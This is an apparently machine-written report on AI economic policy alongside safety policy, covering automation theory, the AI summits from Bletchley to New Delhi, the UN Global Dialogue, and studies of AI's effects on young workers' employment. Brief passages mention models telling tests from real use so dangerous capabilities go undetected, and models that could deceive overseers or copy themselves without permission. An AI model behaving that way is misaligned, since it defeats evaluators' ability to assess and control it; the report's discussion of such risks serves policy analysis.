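# Governing the economic consequences of advanced AI alongside its safety

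## What do AI safety policy and AI economic policy each try to govern?

AI safety policy, or the safety agenda, aims to prevent severe harm from AI through misuse, malfunction or loss of human control. AI economic policy, or the economic agenda, deals with AI's effects on jobs, wages, public revenue, ownership and inequality, within and between countries. Both mostly concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A general-purpose model can write, translate, program and analyse data, whereas earlier systems did one job each. Some of the economic debate is about transformative AI, meaning future AI that would change the economy at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

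On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump signed an order making "Super Intelligence" (SI) the federal government's preferred term for AI, as Compton (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*. "SI" in a US government survey from October 2026 therefore refers to the same technology as "AI" did in September.

A typical safety harm is a hacker using a model to attack critical infrastructure, which is the example of misuse in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper by Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025). The paper's example of a mistake is an AI agent that runs a power grid and burns out a transmission line because it does not know the line needs maintenance. A typical economic harm is a fall in workers' earnings. Four months after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022, writers on one online labour platform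 were earning 5.2% less a month, according to research that Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) summarise in the second *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific review with advisers from more than 30 countries. Nobody had attacked anything, and the chatbot was doing roughly what its makers and users wanted.

### What AI can do in late 2026, and who uses it

Bengio and colleagues report that at the end of 2025, AI agents (systems that act with little human oversight) could reliably finish some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. That figure is already out of date, as the strongest models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have also solved long-standing open problems in mathematics, and they can do office work. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, Willison (2026) describes using OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra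 to turn the Census Bureau's survey data into a chart of AI use by American firms. However, a model that handles expert work can still fail at something easy.

Estimates of how widely AI is used depend a good deal on who is surveyed. Willison's chart, which averages six successive surveys up to early October 2026, shows that 40.7% of American firms with 250 or more employees had used AI in some business function in the previous two weeks, compared with 23.3% of firms with one to four employees. The Census Bureau paper *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 18% of firms of all sizes used AI around the end of 2025, and that these firms employed 32% of workers. Surveys of managers produce much higher figures. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and found that 69% of firms used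 AI.

Surveys of workers fall in between. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, found that about 18% of firms and 41% of workers were using AI in late 2025. By May 2026, 45.2% of employed American adults used generative AI for their jobs, according to Nordqvist (2026) in *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI*, but the same survey put AI's share of total work hours at only 6.3%. A study by Gallup and two partners found that 28% of US employees use AI at least weekly, according to Chalfant (2026) in *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace*. The 6.3% figure is probably the most informative about what happens to workers, because it measures how much working time involves AI, while the others count the people or firms that use it, however long they use it.

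More than a billion people use AI, but adoption is very uneven. Bengio and colleagues report that over half the working-age population uses it in Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, compared with under 10% in many lower-income economies.

### Harm from one incident and harm in the aggregate

Most safety failures that policymakers plan for can start with a single model, user or incident, while economic harm can build up from thousands of systems that each work as intended.

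Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, gave an early statement of this difference. Analysts at the time sorted AI risks into misuse and accidents. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued that this left out structural harms, which come from the way a technology changes everyone's incentives. Their example was the European railway system before the First World War. Interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. On one reading of the war's origins, which historians still dispute, this helped start and widen the war, even though the trains ran as their builders intended. They listed labour displacement as one of AI's structural effects, meaning the loss of work or pay when AI takes over tasks that people did.

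They also suggested telling the cases apart by asking whether a change in one agent's behaviour would have made much difference. If someone stops the hacker, the attack on the grid does not happen. But if the owner of a translation firm refuses on principle to use AI, customers can go to a cheaper rival, and the translators lose their work anyway, perhaps a year later. If one AI company withholds its model, the rival firm buys another.

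Responsibility for economic harm is hard to assign. Investigators of a cyberattack can look for the attacker and ask whether the developer's safeguards were adequate. But when translators' pay falls, the developer has sold a useful product, firms have cut their costs and customers have paid less. Shah and colleagues exclude structural risks like this from their safety plan. They write that such risks are much harder for a developer to address because they often call for new norms or institutions.

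The distinction is blurry, and it is most useful for judging which remedy could work. Zwetsloot and Dafoe give the example of a fatal 2018 crash involving an Uber self-driving car. The crash looked at first like a purely technical failure, but the car had detected the victim early enough to brake. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors. Competitive pressure can therefore contribute to an accident, and better engineering alone would not have removed that pressure.

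It also affects what anyone can test before a model goes on sale. Shah and colleagues describe a procedure to check for potential misuse. Developers choose tasks that stand in for a dangerous capability, such as hacking, and decide what score would make serious misuse plausible. If a model reaches that score, they add safeguards, and a "red team" then tries to break them. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. Still, the procedure produces evidence about a particular model before release.

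No comparable test exists for wages. Researchers can measure how well a model translates contracts, which gives some indication of which occupations to watch. Bengio and colleagues caution that such benchmarks may not reliably predict changes in employment or pay, because these also depend on how firms deploy the system and how labour markets respond. The same model might replace a translator in one office and make a translator in another more productive. AI safety policy and AI economic policy both face what Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma, in which acting early risks bad policy and waiting for proof risks acting too late. The dilemma seems worse for economic harm because so much of the evidence can only come after a model is released.

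Safety policy and economic policy also involve different government departments. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order President Trump signed in June 2026, covers frontier models with advanced hacking ability. It directs the Treasury, the Department of War (through the National Security Agency) and Homeland Security (through its cybersecurity agency) to build a classified test of models' cyber capabilities, in consultation with the Commerce Department's standards institute and others. They must also create a voluntary scheme under which developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order creates no licensing requirement. The Department of Labor does not appear in it, and the Treasury's other task is to set up a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities,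 which is unrelated to taxes or incomes.

The British government's AI Security Institute tests frontier models and studies their risks, while separate bodies study AI's economic effects. In January 2026 the technology secretary launched an AI and the Future of Work Unit to monitor effects on the labour market and advise on when new policies should start. Markson (2026) reported in *New cross-government AI and Future of Work Unit launched* that the unit draws on the Treasury and the ministries for work and pensions, education and business. The Treasury and the technology department also set up an AI Economics Institute to study productivity, labour markets and growth. Later in 2026 the government abolished the technology department and divided its duties among three others, according to the official page for the *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology*.

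### What automation does to workers

*Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) explains automation in terms of tasks. Producing anything takes many tasks, and a firm assigns each one to either people or capital, which includes machines and software. Automation moves tasks from people to capital (the displacement effect). Two things can offset this. Cheaper production can raise demand for people in the remaining tasks (the productivity effect), and new tasks can appear in which people do better than machines (the reinstatement effect).

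A simple identity connects these effects to pay:

Wage bill = value added × labour share

The wage bill is everything employers pay for labour. Value added is what a firm earns from sales after paying for its supplies. The labour share is the part of value added that goes to workers, and the rest goes to the owners of capital. For a whole country, the labour share is calculated from national income instead.

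A hypothetical firm employs ten translators, each earning £40,000 a year, and adopts AI. To keep the sums simple, wages stay fixed, and both the fee for the AI system and the owner's profit count as income to capital.

| Stage | Value added | Translators | Wage bill | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | £500,000 | 10 | £400,000 | 80% |
| AI writes the first drafts | £500,000 | 6 | £240,000 | 48% |
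| Lower prices bring in more orders | £750,000 | 9 | £360,000 | 48% |
| The firm adds a new service | £900,000 | 12 | £480,000 | 53% |

When AI starts writing first drafts, six people can handle the work of ten. Four lose their jobs, and the £160,000 they earned now goes to the firm's owner and the AI company. If the firm then cuts its prices and attracts enough new business to raise value added by half, it can hire three people back. Value added would have to rise by two-thirds, to about £833,000, for the wage bill to return to its original level. If the firm then starts to certify machine translations of medical records and hires three more people to do it, it will employ more translators than it did at the start, but their share of value added will have fallen from 80% to 53%, which a count of jobs alone would not show.

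A firm may not get past the second row. Acemoglu and Restrepo find that automation on its own always lowers the labour share in the industry where it happens, and that it can lower total demand for labour even while productivity rises. Demand is most likely to fall when the new technology is only slightly better than the workers it replaces, especially if those workers were low-paid. If AI drafts cost nearly as much as human ones, the firm cannot cut its prices and the extra orders never come.

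In the simplest version of Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, tasks lie along a line from *N* − 1 to *N*. Capital performs every task up to a point *I*, people perform the rest, and the labour share equals *N* − *I*. Automation raises *I*, and new tasks raise *N*, so labour keeps its share only if *N* rises as fast as *I*. In the past it often did. About half of American employment growth between 1980 and 2015 came in occupations where job titles or tasks changed. But they also estimate that in the three decades before their study, and so before the present generation of AI, displacement sped up while the creation of new tasks weakened.

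This account assumes that people will remain better than machines at some of the new tasks. In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, Korinek (2024) considers what would happen if they did not. In an industrial economy, output is *Y* = *A F*(*K*, *L*), where *A* is technology, *K* capital and *L* labour. Firms can build more capital, but the supply of workers grows slowly. Korinek argues that this scarcity of workers is why pay rose along with output, which has grown about 20-fold in advanced countries since the Industrial Revolution. If AI and robots could do any work a person can, including certifying medical records, the formula would become *Y* = *A F*(*K*, *L* + *M*), where *M* is machines that substitute perfectly for workers. Firms could then build more machines to do the work, and labour would lose its special position as the scarce input.

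Korinek takes as a premise that AI will eventually do nearly all valuable work more cheaply than people. According to Bengio and colleagues, many of the disagreements among economists about AI and jobs stem from different views on this premise.

### Promoting AI and managing its consequences

Governments use the word "economic" both for policies meant to speed up firms' adoption of AI and for policies meant to deal with its effects on workers, tax revenue and ownership. These aims can conflict, and the economic agenda in this report covers only the second.

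In official statements, AI economic policy more often means promoting AI. Trump's June order, which is mainly about cybersecurity, opens by crediting his administration with "accelerating responsible AI adoption across government and industry". Britain moved most of its AI policy into a new business department and gave the AI minister a seat in cabinet. One technology executive welcomed the change as a sign that the government saw AI's importance to the future economy, according to ITPro's *AI minister secures cabinet seat as DSIT merged with new business department*.

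Korinek lists eight challenges that managing the consequences of AI could involve: income distribution, education, social and political stability, macroeconomic policy, competition law, intellectual property, the environment and global governance. A rise in the number of firms using AI would be a success for a policy of promoting it, but the work on most of Korinek's challenges would only start at that point.

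Some measures both promote economic growth and help workers. The announcement of Britain's Future of Work Unit promised both, and came with a plan to fund AI training for every adult. Such training might help a translator keep her job at a firm that uses AI, or find another if the firm lets her go. A tax break for buying AI software is easier to classify, because it would speed up the translation firm's move from the first row of the table to the second without helping the four people who leave.

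Governments cannot easily avoid the conflict by promoting only the harmless uses, because, as Bengio and colleagues observe, the productivity gains and the risks to workers often come from the same applications. *The Future of AI Policy Is the Future of Competing Demands* (2025), an overview from the American research institute RAND, treats the speed of adoption as one of the hard choices. RAND's researchers see possible benefits for productivity and the federal debt, but "limited visibility" into what will happen in the labour market.

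## How did economic consequences enter international talks that began with safety?

International talks on AI took their present form in November 2023, when the British government held the AI Safety Summit, a closed event about risk, at Bletchley Park. The fourth summit in the series, in New Delhi in February 2026, drew 300,000 people and was "more of a tradeshow than a policy conference", according to *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), an account by participants from Brookings, an American think tank. By then the United Nations had begun its own talks, with a wider membership and a mandate that included economic questions from the start.

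One interpretation of this history is that governments kept working on safety and added jobs, skills and the gap between countries to the agenda. Another is that adoption and growth displaced safety. A declaration that heavily promotes AI may still contain almost nothing about what happens to workers.

### What governments signed at the four summits

Each summit ended with a non-binding declaration.

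| Summit | Severe risk | Jobs | Adoption | Who signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Possible "catastrophic" harm from frontier models | One mention of employment, as an area where AI is already in use | General praise of AI's opportunities | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China |
| Seoul, May 2024 | A plan to set thresholds for severe risk | Retraining | Support for AI in manufacturing, logistics and finance | 10 countries and the EU (leaders); 27 and the EU (ministers); not China |
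| Paris, February 2025 | Credit for earlier safety work, no thresholds | The future of work as a priority | Access, innovation and growth | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union; not the US or Britain |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Security and trust in general terms | Voluntary principles for retraining | Wide adoption as a route to development | 90 countries, the EU and a UN fund, including the US, Britain and China |

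*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberate or not, from the most capable models. The signatories were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They set out to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to make policies that matched them.

Economic matters are a minor part of the text. The signatories welcomed efforts to promote inclusive growth and wanted to help developing countries build their capacity to use AI. Employment appears once, in a list of areas of daily life where AI was already in use, and the next paragraph begins with a remark that AI also poses risks in those areas. Together, the two passages could be read as a warning about lost jobs, though not an explicit one.

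Six months later, in Seoul, leaders called safety, innovation and inclusivity "interrelated goals". This changed the frame, but not at the expense of safety. The Australian government's copy of *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) includes a longer statement by ministers, whose safety passages are more specific than anything from Bletchley. The ministers planned to work with companies and researchers to identify the thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards. Their examples of what might count included a model that could meaningfully help a terrorist group make a biological weapon, or one that could deceive its overseers or copy itself without permission. They hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit.

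The same ministers promised to support AI adoption in industry and to explore how workers could retrain as "confident users and developers of AI". They treated workers mainly as people who needed to learn the new tools. They also said that AI might help to strengthen social safety nets, but did not suggest that it might cause more people to need them.

Jobs became a subject in their own right at the Paris summit. Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025) reproduces the closing statement, in which the signatories made the future of work one of their priorities and proposed a network of observatories to study AI's effects on the job market. They also credited the earlier summits with progress on safety, but the statement does not contain the thresholds that ministers had hoped to have ready by then.

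The United States and Britain refused to sign the summit's statement, Business Standard reported. JD Vance, the American vice president, had criticised "hand-wringing about safety" in his speech there. The British government complained that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. The United States therefore wanted less discussion of risk, while Britain objected partly because the statement covered it too little.

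The New Delhi declaration had the most signatories of any summit text and the least material on danger. The words "safety", "risk" and "jobs" do not appear in the declaration, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026). Its signatories describe "wide-scale adoption" as having unprecedented potential for economic and social development. The section on secure and trusted AI recognises the importance of voluntary measures led by industry. In the section on "human capital", the signatories take note of voluntary principles for retraining. The declaration omits the observatories included in the Paris text. Between Paris and New Delhi, the summit texts lost much of their material on labour, as well as what remained on safety.

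At the summit, AI companies also made two voluntary pledges outside the declaration, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (2026). One was to generate evidence on how AI affects jobs, skills and productivity, which governments could use in making policy. That could be valuable, since the companies know better than anyone how people use their models. But it leaves governments dependent on the companies for evidence about the effects of the companies' own products.

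### How a safety report came to cover jobs

The *International AI Safety Report* has developed differently from the declarations. The governments at Bletchley wanted a shared scientific account of frontier risks, and they placed that work within "a wider global approach to understanding the impact of AI in our societies". This wording gave the scientists who later wrote the report some room to look beyond those risks. They published an interim version in May 2024, in time for the Seoul summit, and full editions in January 2025 and February 2026.

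The report sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Systemic risks come from the wide use of AI across society, and the interim version already listed labour-market effects among them. That version appeared nine months before the Paris summit, and before Donald Trump returned to the White House, so governments that had tired of safety cannot have added these effects as a substitute for it.

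Bengio and colleagues narrowed the 2026 edition to "emerging" risks, meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They dropped the 2025 edition's coverage of bias, environmental damage, privacy and copyright, partly to complement the work of the UN's new scientific panel. They kept the labour market, which now shares the chapter on systemic risks with only one other topic, the risk to human autonomy.

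The likely reason is that the threat to jobs grows as models become more capable. A model that can handle a week of office work threatens more jobs than one that can only draft an email. On that view, labour-market disruption belongs in a report on frontier risk for much the same reason as hacking does. Copyright disputes, by contrast, are mostly about the data a company used for training, and they would exist even if models stopped improving.

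Economists also contributed to the report. Daron Acemoglu, co-author of the task model of automation, is one of its senior advisers, and Anton Korinek was an informal reviewer. The 2026 edition draws on new scenarios and forecasts from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, and the Forecasting Research Institute.

The report classified labour disruption as a systemic risk, which placed economic harm alongside cyberattacks and biological weapons in an official scientific document. But governments had commissioned only a review of evidence. The report makes no policy recommendations, and no one has to act on its contents, including the governments that nominate its advisers.

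### The American case for growth

Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office and led the American delegation in New Delhi, made the clearest attack on the safety agenda. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (Kratsios, 2026), he welcomed the summits' move from safety to action and then to impact, but suspected that the change was mostly cosmetic. He complained that too many international forums, including the UN's new dialogue on AI, kept up "a general atmosphere of fear", and added that "we totally reject global governance of AI."

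Kratsios's argument was partly about development. He said that a focus on "speculative risks" protects established companies from competition and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy. He named finance and a shortage of technical expertise as the two additional barriers these countries face, and announced American programmes to address both, all built around exports of American chips, cloud services and models. The speech offers no evidence that safety rules have kept any country from using AI.

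Kratsios mentioned workers in the speech as a domestic matter. He said the administration wanted Congress to pass a national framework that would safeguard "our workers, families, and communities", because Americans would not adopt AI they did not trust.

The United States still signed the New Delhi declaration. The declaration's references to voluntary and non-binding measures probably made signing easier. Brookings interprets the signature to mean that Washington may accept non-binding cooperation while opposing binding rules and new international bodies.

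Growth was also prominent in June 2026, when the United States and 34 other countries signed a joint statement at a Washington summit on supply chains for chips and minerals. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes the statement as favouring a "pro-growth approach to AI". China was meanwhile gathering support for a World AI Cooperation Organization, and 29 countries had agreed by late July to establish it.

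The G7 leaders met in Évian, France, from 15 to 17 June, ten days before the Washington summit. For the first time, the hosts invited AI executives, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Mistral AI, who discussed regulation and infrastructure with the leaders over a working lunch. In one of their nine declarations, the leaders called for chatbots that adapt to a child's age and for joint action against AI-generated images of child abuse. The other AI discussions were mainly about supply chains, infrastructure and sharing information on incidents.

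Évian is hard to fit into either reading. Child protection and incident sharing are safety measures of a sort, but they are some distance from the catastrophic harms discussed at Bletchley. The leaders' texts left out the G7's Hiroshima Process, a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, though officials had updated its reporting scheme only a month earlier. Tanner and colleagues describe the summit in some detail but report nothing from it about jobs or wages.

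### The United Nations begins with development

The UN's talks came from the Global Digital Compact, which the General Assembly adopted in September 2024, rather than from Bletchley. In August 2025 the Assembly agreed by consensus on resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), which sets out how a new scientific panel and a new annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance will be established and run. Both bodies are limited to non-military AI.

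Under the resolution, the Dialogue is meant to help AI contribute to the UN's development goals and to close digital divides "between and within countries". Governments listed seven topics for it. The first is safe and trustworthy AI, the second is the shortage of capacity in developing countries, and the third is AI's "social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications". The others are compatible rules, human rights, human oversight and open-source AI. The UN's mandate therefore included economic consequences from the beginning, though only as one of six kinds of implication within the third topic.

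The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, chosen from more than 2,600 candidates (United Nations, 2026). They serve for three years in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest. No more than two can share a nationality or an employer, and none can work for the UN. One co-chair comes from a developed country and the other from a developing one. The panel picked Yoshua Bengio, who also chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines.

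The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI must publish a yearly report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". It released the first, the *Preliminary Report*, on 1 July 2026. The report covers seven domains, including economic implications, security and human rights. Its central warning, however, is about safety: current safeguards cannot keep up with AI's growing capabilities. The report also describes the same evidence dilemma as the *International AI Safety Report*.

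Bengio and Ressa declined to make recommendations, saying this would politicise the panel's work. The UN now has a scientific body that covers economic effects and loss of control in the same report, as the *International AI Safety Report* does, and neither group of scientists tells governments how to respond.

### What governments and everyone else wanted from Geneva

The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. It was open to all 193 UN members, and 163 countries sent delegations, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. About 3,000 people took part, including more than 60 ministers. The United States sent a senior adviser from Kratsios's office, who spoke about adoption, economic growth and liberty.

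The organisers had folded the resolution's seven topics into four themes. Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting* gives them in this order:

- AI opportunities and implications, including economic ones
- bridging AI divides
- safe, secure and trustworthy AI
- human rights, transparency and human oversight

Safety had moved from first place in the resolution to third in the programme. In *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Aneja and Gupta (2026) of Digital Futures Lab, an Indian research group, see in this order an assumption that more access to AI is always good and that a country with less of it just has a gap to fill. They argue that this assumption hides the question of who profits when AI spreads. Their point is useful for the economic agenda because a country could close its "AI divide" by buying foreign services and send much of the gain abroad. But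 the order of a conference programme is weak evidence of what governments care about.

The consultations before the meeting provide better evidence. Between January and June, governments, companies, researchers and campaign groups sent more than 1,500 written submissions. IT-Online reported that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most of the other groups ranked safety first. Transparency, human oversight and the theme that includes economic implications also ranked high.

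This suggests that the world has not simply moved on from safety. Concern about safety also does not seem confined to rich countries, because Aneja and Gupta report that more than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa. However, civil society groups sent the largest share, and people who write to a UN consultation on AI governance are not a representative sample of the public.

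The ranking is a weaker guide to demand for economic policy, because of how the organisers put the question. The question, reproduced in the OECD's reply (2026), let respondents choose at most four priorities from a list based on the resolution's topics. The list had no separate option for jobs, wages or taxes, so a trade union worried about layoffs would have ticked the same box as a language institute worried about chatbots that cannot speak Welsh. Capacity-building, the governments' top priority, is also partly economic, since it includes the computing power and skills that a poorer country needs to share in the gains. But it addresses inequality between countries and would not necessarily help a worker who loses a job.

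Afterwards the two co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, summarised what they had heard. They saw agreement emerging in four areas, which UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out:

- AI holds promise for development but has wide implications, economic ones included.
- Gaps in infrastructure, computing power and skills decide which countries benefit.
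- Human rights, and children in particular, need protection.
- No government or company can govern AI alone.

None of the four points is specifically about the misuse of frontier models or loss of control over them, and none is about jobs. Delegates may still have discussed both subjects, because a list of points on which 163 delegations are starting to agree will leave out whatever still divides them. According to IISD, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the meeting that his own four priorities were safety, red lines, capacity and transparency, in that order. He also called for a global system to govern AI, as Tanner and colleagues report, and for common baselines for frontier systems and shared methods to verify them.

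The next Dialogue is due in New York in May 2027. Its co-chairs must consult governments beforehand and try to agree on "common understandings" about priorities. The Assembly has not yet decided whether the Dialogue should continue, so there may not be a third.

### Did the agenda widen, or did growth crowd safety out?

The best support for widening the talks beyond safety comes from the ministers who met in Seoul and from two scientific reports. The ministers added innovation and retraining while making their safety plans more detailed. The *International AI Safety Report* covered labour from its interim version onwards and kept it when it dropped other subjects. The UN panel covered economic implications and security in one assessment. Tanner and colleagues record that policy specialists who met in late July to discuss the summer's summits noticed that both reports now dealt with labour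 disruption, biosecurity and human autonomy.

The case that growth crowded out safety rests mainly on the New Delhi declaration, the June statement by 35 countries and Kratsios's speech. The lack of thresholds in Paris also supports it. Ministers from 27 countries had set a deadline for that task, but the next summit's statement did not mention it.

The summit texts may have changed partly because different countries were signing them. Twenty-eight countries signed the Bletchley text and 90 signed the New Delhi one. Many of the New Delhi signatories had no frontier AI company to regulate but had a strong interest in getting access to the technology. Brookings attributes the turn towards adoption partly to this fear of exclusion. If that is right, safety could fade from the declarations without any of the original signatories losing interest in it. But this cannot explain all of the change,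 because the United States signed both texts and its position did change.

Declarations are also a poor guide to what governments do at home. In May 2026, three months after signing a text that did not contain the word "safety", the United States agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release. The American safety institute (the government body that tests frontier models) is now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and it still convenes an international network of such institutes. Trump's June order then gave the government a way to see powerful models early. Safety work has survived in technical bodies and in agreements with individual companies, where it attracts less attention than it did at Bletchley. But the retreat from safety extends beyond declarations, since the European Union has postponed the AI Act's obligations for high-risk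 systems by 16 months.

Supporters of AI adoption have also found safety useful. Kanishka Narayan, then Britain's AI minister, wrote in a foreword to the 2026 *International AI Safety Report* that shared understanding of AI would build trust and "enable adoption". Kratsios made a similar argument about trust in New Delhi, and a participant in Geneva said, "Adoption moves at the speed of trust", according to a United Nations transcript. This argument gives a government that mainly wants growth a reason to pay for testing. It is a weaker reason than the one the Bletchley signatories gave, because it covers only dangers that would put customers off and so leaves out risks the public has not noticed.

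The agenda widened among scientists and at the UN, but in the summit declarations, adoption replaced much of the text on safety. Neither change produced much on managing economic consequences. The four summit texts offer retraining, a proposed network of observatories and general hopes that everyone will share in the benefits. They do not mention wages or taxes, and no government promised to support people who lose their work. Civil society groups noticed the gap in Geneva, where the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* called for labour and social impacts to become core issues of AI governance.

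## What is known about AI's effects on jobs, wages and growth?

By mid-2026, researchers had found no sign that AI was causing widespread job losses. They had found that American firms were hiring fewer young people in occupations where AI can do much of the work, though they disagreed about how much of the drop AI caused. Average pay had barely changed. Forecasts range from almost no extra growth to an economy many times larger in which workers receive almost none of the income.

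### Young workers in the United States

Much of the debate starts from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a study of records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for American firms. The study followed between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month at a fixed set of firms, from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorted occupations into five groups by AI exposure, an estimate of how much of an occupation's work a language model could do or speed up, and compared how employment had changed in each group since ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

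Employment grew by about 6% in the whole sample and by about 4% in the most exposed group. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, it fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. For every 100 young workers in each set of occupations in November 2022, there were 89 in the exposed occupations by June 2026 and 110 in the rest. The study's main result is that the first number is 19% below the second. There was no such gap among experienced workers, and employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10%.

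The first version of the study, from August 2025, reported a 13% decline, but it used a different method, which adjusted for what was happening at each firm. On the newer, simpler measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025, so it has since widened by four percentage points, not the six suggested by comparing the two versions. In a summary of the revision, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), the same researchers acknowledge that the firm-adjusted estimates still point the same way but have become more sensitive to the details of the method. This is a weakness because the adjustment helped rule out the possibility that young people in exposed occupations simply work at firms that are doing badly.

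The gap comes from hiring. Recent graduates are less likely than before to find a job in highly exposed occupations such as customer service, but young workers already in these occupations have become less likely to leave or lose their jobs. That drop was at least as large as the one among young workers in the least exposed occupations. Base pay has followed much the same trend in more and less exposed occupations, but the data leave out bonuses, commissions and shares, which make up a large part of pay in many exposed occupations. Wages also often adjust slowly, so any effect may not have appeared yet.

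The best evidence that AI is responsible for the fall in young workers' employment comes from how people use it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic data that classify conversations with its model Claude by whether the user hands over a task or works on it with the model. Young workers' employment fell in occupations where people mostly hand tasks over, but not in the same way where they mostly work with the model. In the latter occupations, employment of workers over 40 rose slightly. A slump in technology hiring cannot easily explain this pattern, and the gap remains when the researchers exclude technology firms or control for interest rates and remote work. However, Lambert and Schindler, who used social media profiles and job postings, found that remote work accounted for much of the gap.

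Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces knowledge that people can learn from textbooks, which is most of what a new graduate has to offer. It is worse at replacing what people learn on the job.

When the researchers account for the share of graduates in each occupation, the estimated gap between the most and least exposed groups shrinks from 18 percentage points to 9, and the smaller figure is only weakly significant. Part of the original gap may therefore reflect a worse market for graduates that is unrelated to AI, caused for example by disrupted schooling during the pandemic. But if AI mainly replaces what people learn at university, accounting for education also removes part of AI's effect.

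Exposed occupations also boomed early in the pandemic, so some decline was to be expected. The relative position of young workers in these occupations has fallen by about 30 points since its peak in mid-2020. Roughly the first 13 points reversed the boom by November 2022, and the other 17 came afterwards.

A more serious problem is that the gap is much smaller in national data. Between 2022 and 2024, ADP's payroll records show a gap of 13.2 points between the most and least exposed groups, whereas the American Community Survey, a large government survey, shows 2.2 points, with a margin of error that includes zero. ADP's sample overrepresents large firms and people in exposed occupations. A Census Bureau study by Lee Tucker, which uses administrative records, does find similar patterns by age and industry. Hiring of young people in exposed occupations seems to have slowed at the firms in ADP's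 sample, but the national effect could be much smaller than 19%.

### Workers and workplaces in Denmark

The payroll study has no information on which firms use AI, but Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) collected it for Denmark in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*. In late 2024, they and the national statistics office surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations, including accounting, journalism, software development and teaching. They linked the answers to official monthly records of each person's earnings, hours and occupation up to December 2024.

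They then compared changes in earnings, hours and wages between people who used chatbots and similar people who did not. The estimated effects were all close to zero, and they rule out an average effect of more than 2% in either direction. The same is true for people who used chatbots every day, and there was no significant effect in any of the 11 occupations. An earlier version of the study, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, reached the same result.

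Work had changed more than pay. In workplaces that encouraged staff to use chatbots, bought them for staff and provided training, 28% of workers used them daily and 19% said they saved more than an hour a day. Most users (85%) spent the time they saved on other tasks. Some of these were new, such as checking a chatbot's output or writing rules for its use. Users were also more likely than non-users to have moved to a different occupation. The earnings of those who moved grew 12 percentage points faster than other employed people's, but they were too few to raise the average.

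Humlum and Vestergaard also found that employment of young workers in exposed occupations had fallen in Denmark, as in the United States, but no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at those that did not. This is the best evidence against blaming AI for the decline, because if chatbots were replacing junior staff, employment should have fallen fastest at the workplaces that used chatbots most.

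The Danish evidence does not settle the matter, because comparing firms misses any effect that AI has on all of them. A firm that doesn't use AI might still stop hiring junior staff because its managers expect to need fewer in a year or two, or because it is losing orders to a rival that does use AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues raise both problems with studies of this kind. The Danish records also end in December 2024, when the typical tool was a chatbot that answered questions, so they don't cover the AI agents of 2026.

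### Exposure, displacement and "AI washing"

In one widely used measure, a task is directly exposed to AI if a language model could at least halve the time it takes. A high exposure score therefore does not mean that a job will soon disappear. Translation gets the same score whether faster drafts eliminate translators' jobs or bring in enough new orders to keep them employed. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists which occupations would grow by 2030 and found no relationship between the economists' answers and the exposure scores.

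Wages can also move in the opposite direction from employment. Economists David Autor and Neil Thompson argue that the effect depends on which tasks a machine takes over. If it takes over the simple tasks, the remaining work requires more expertise, so fewer people may be employed, at higher wages. If it takes over the expert tasks, more people can do the remaining work, and wages may fall.

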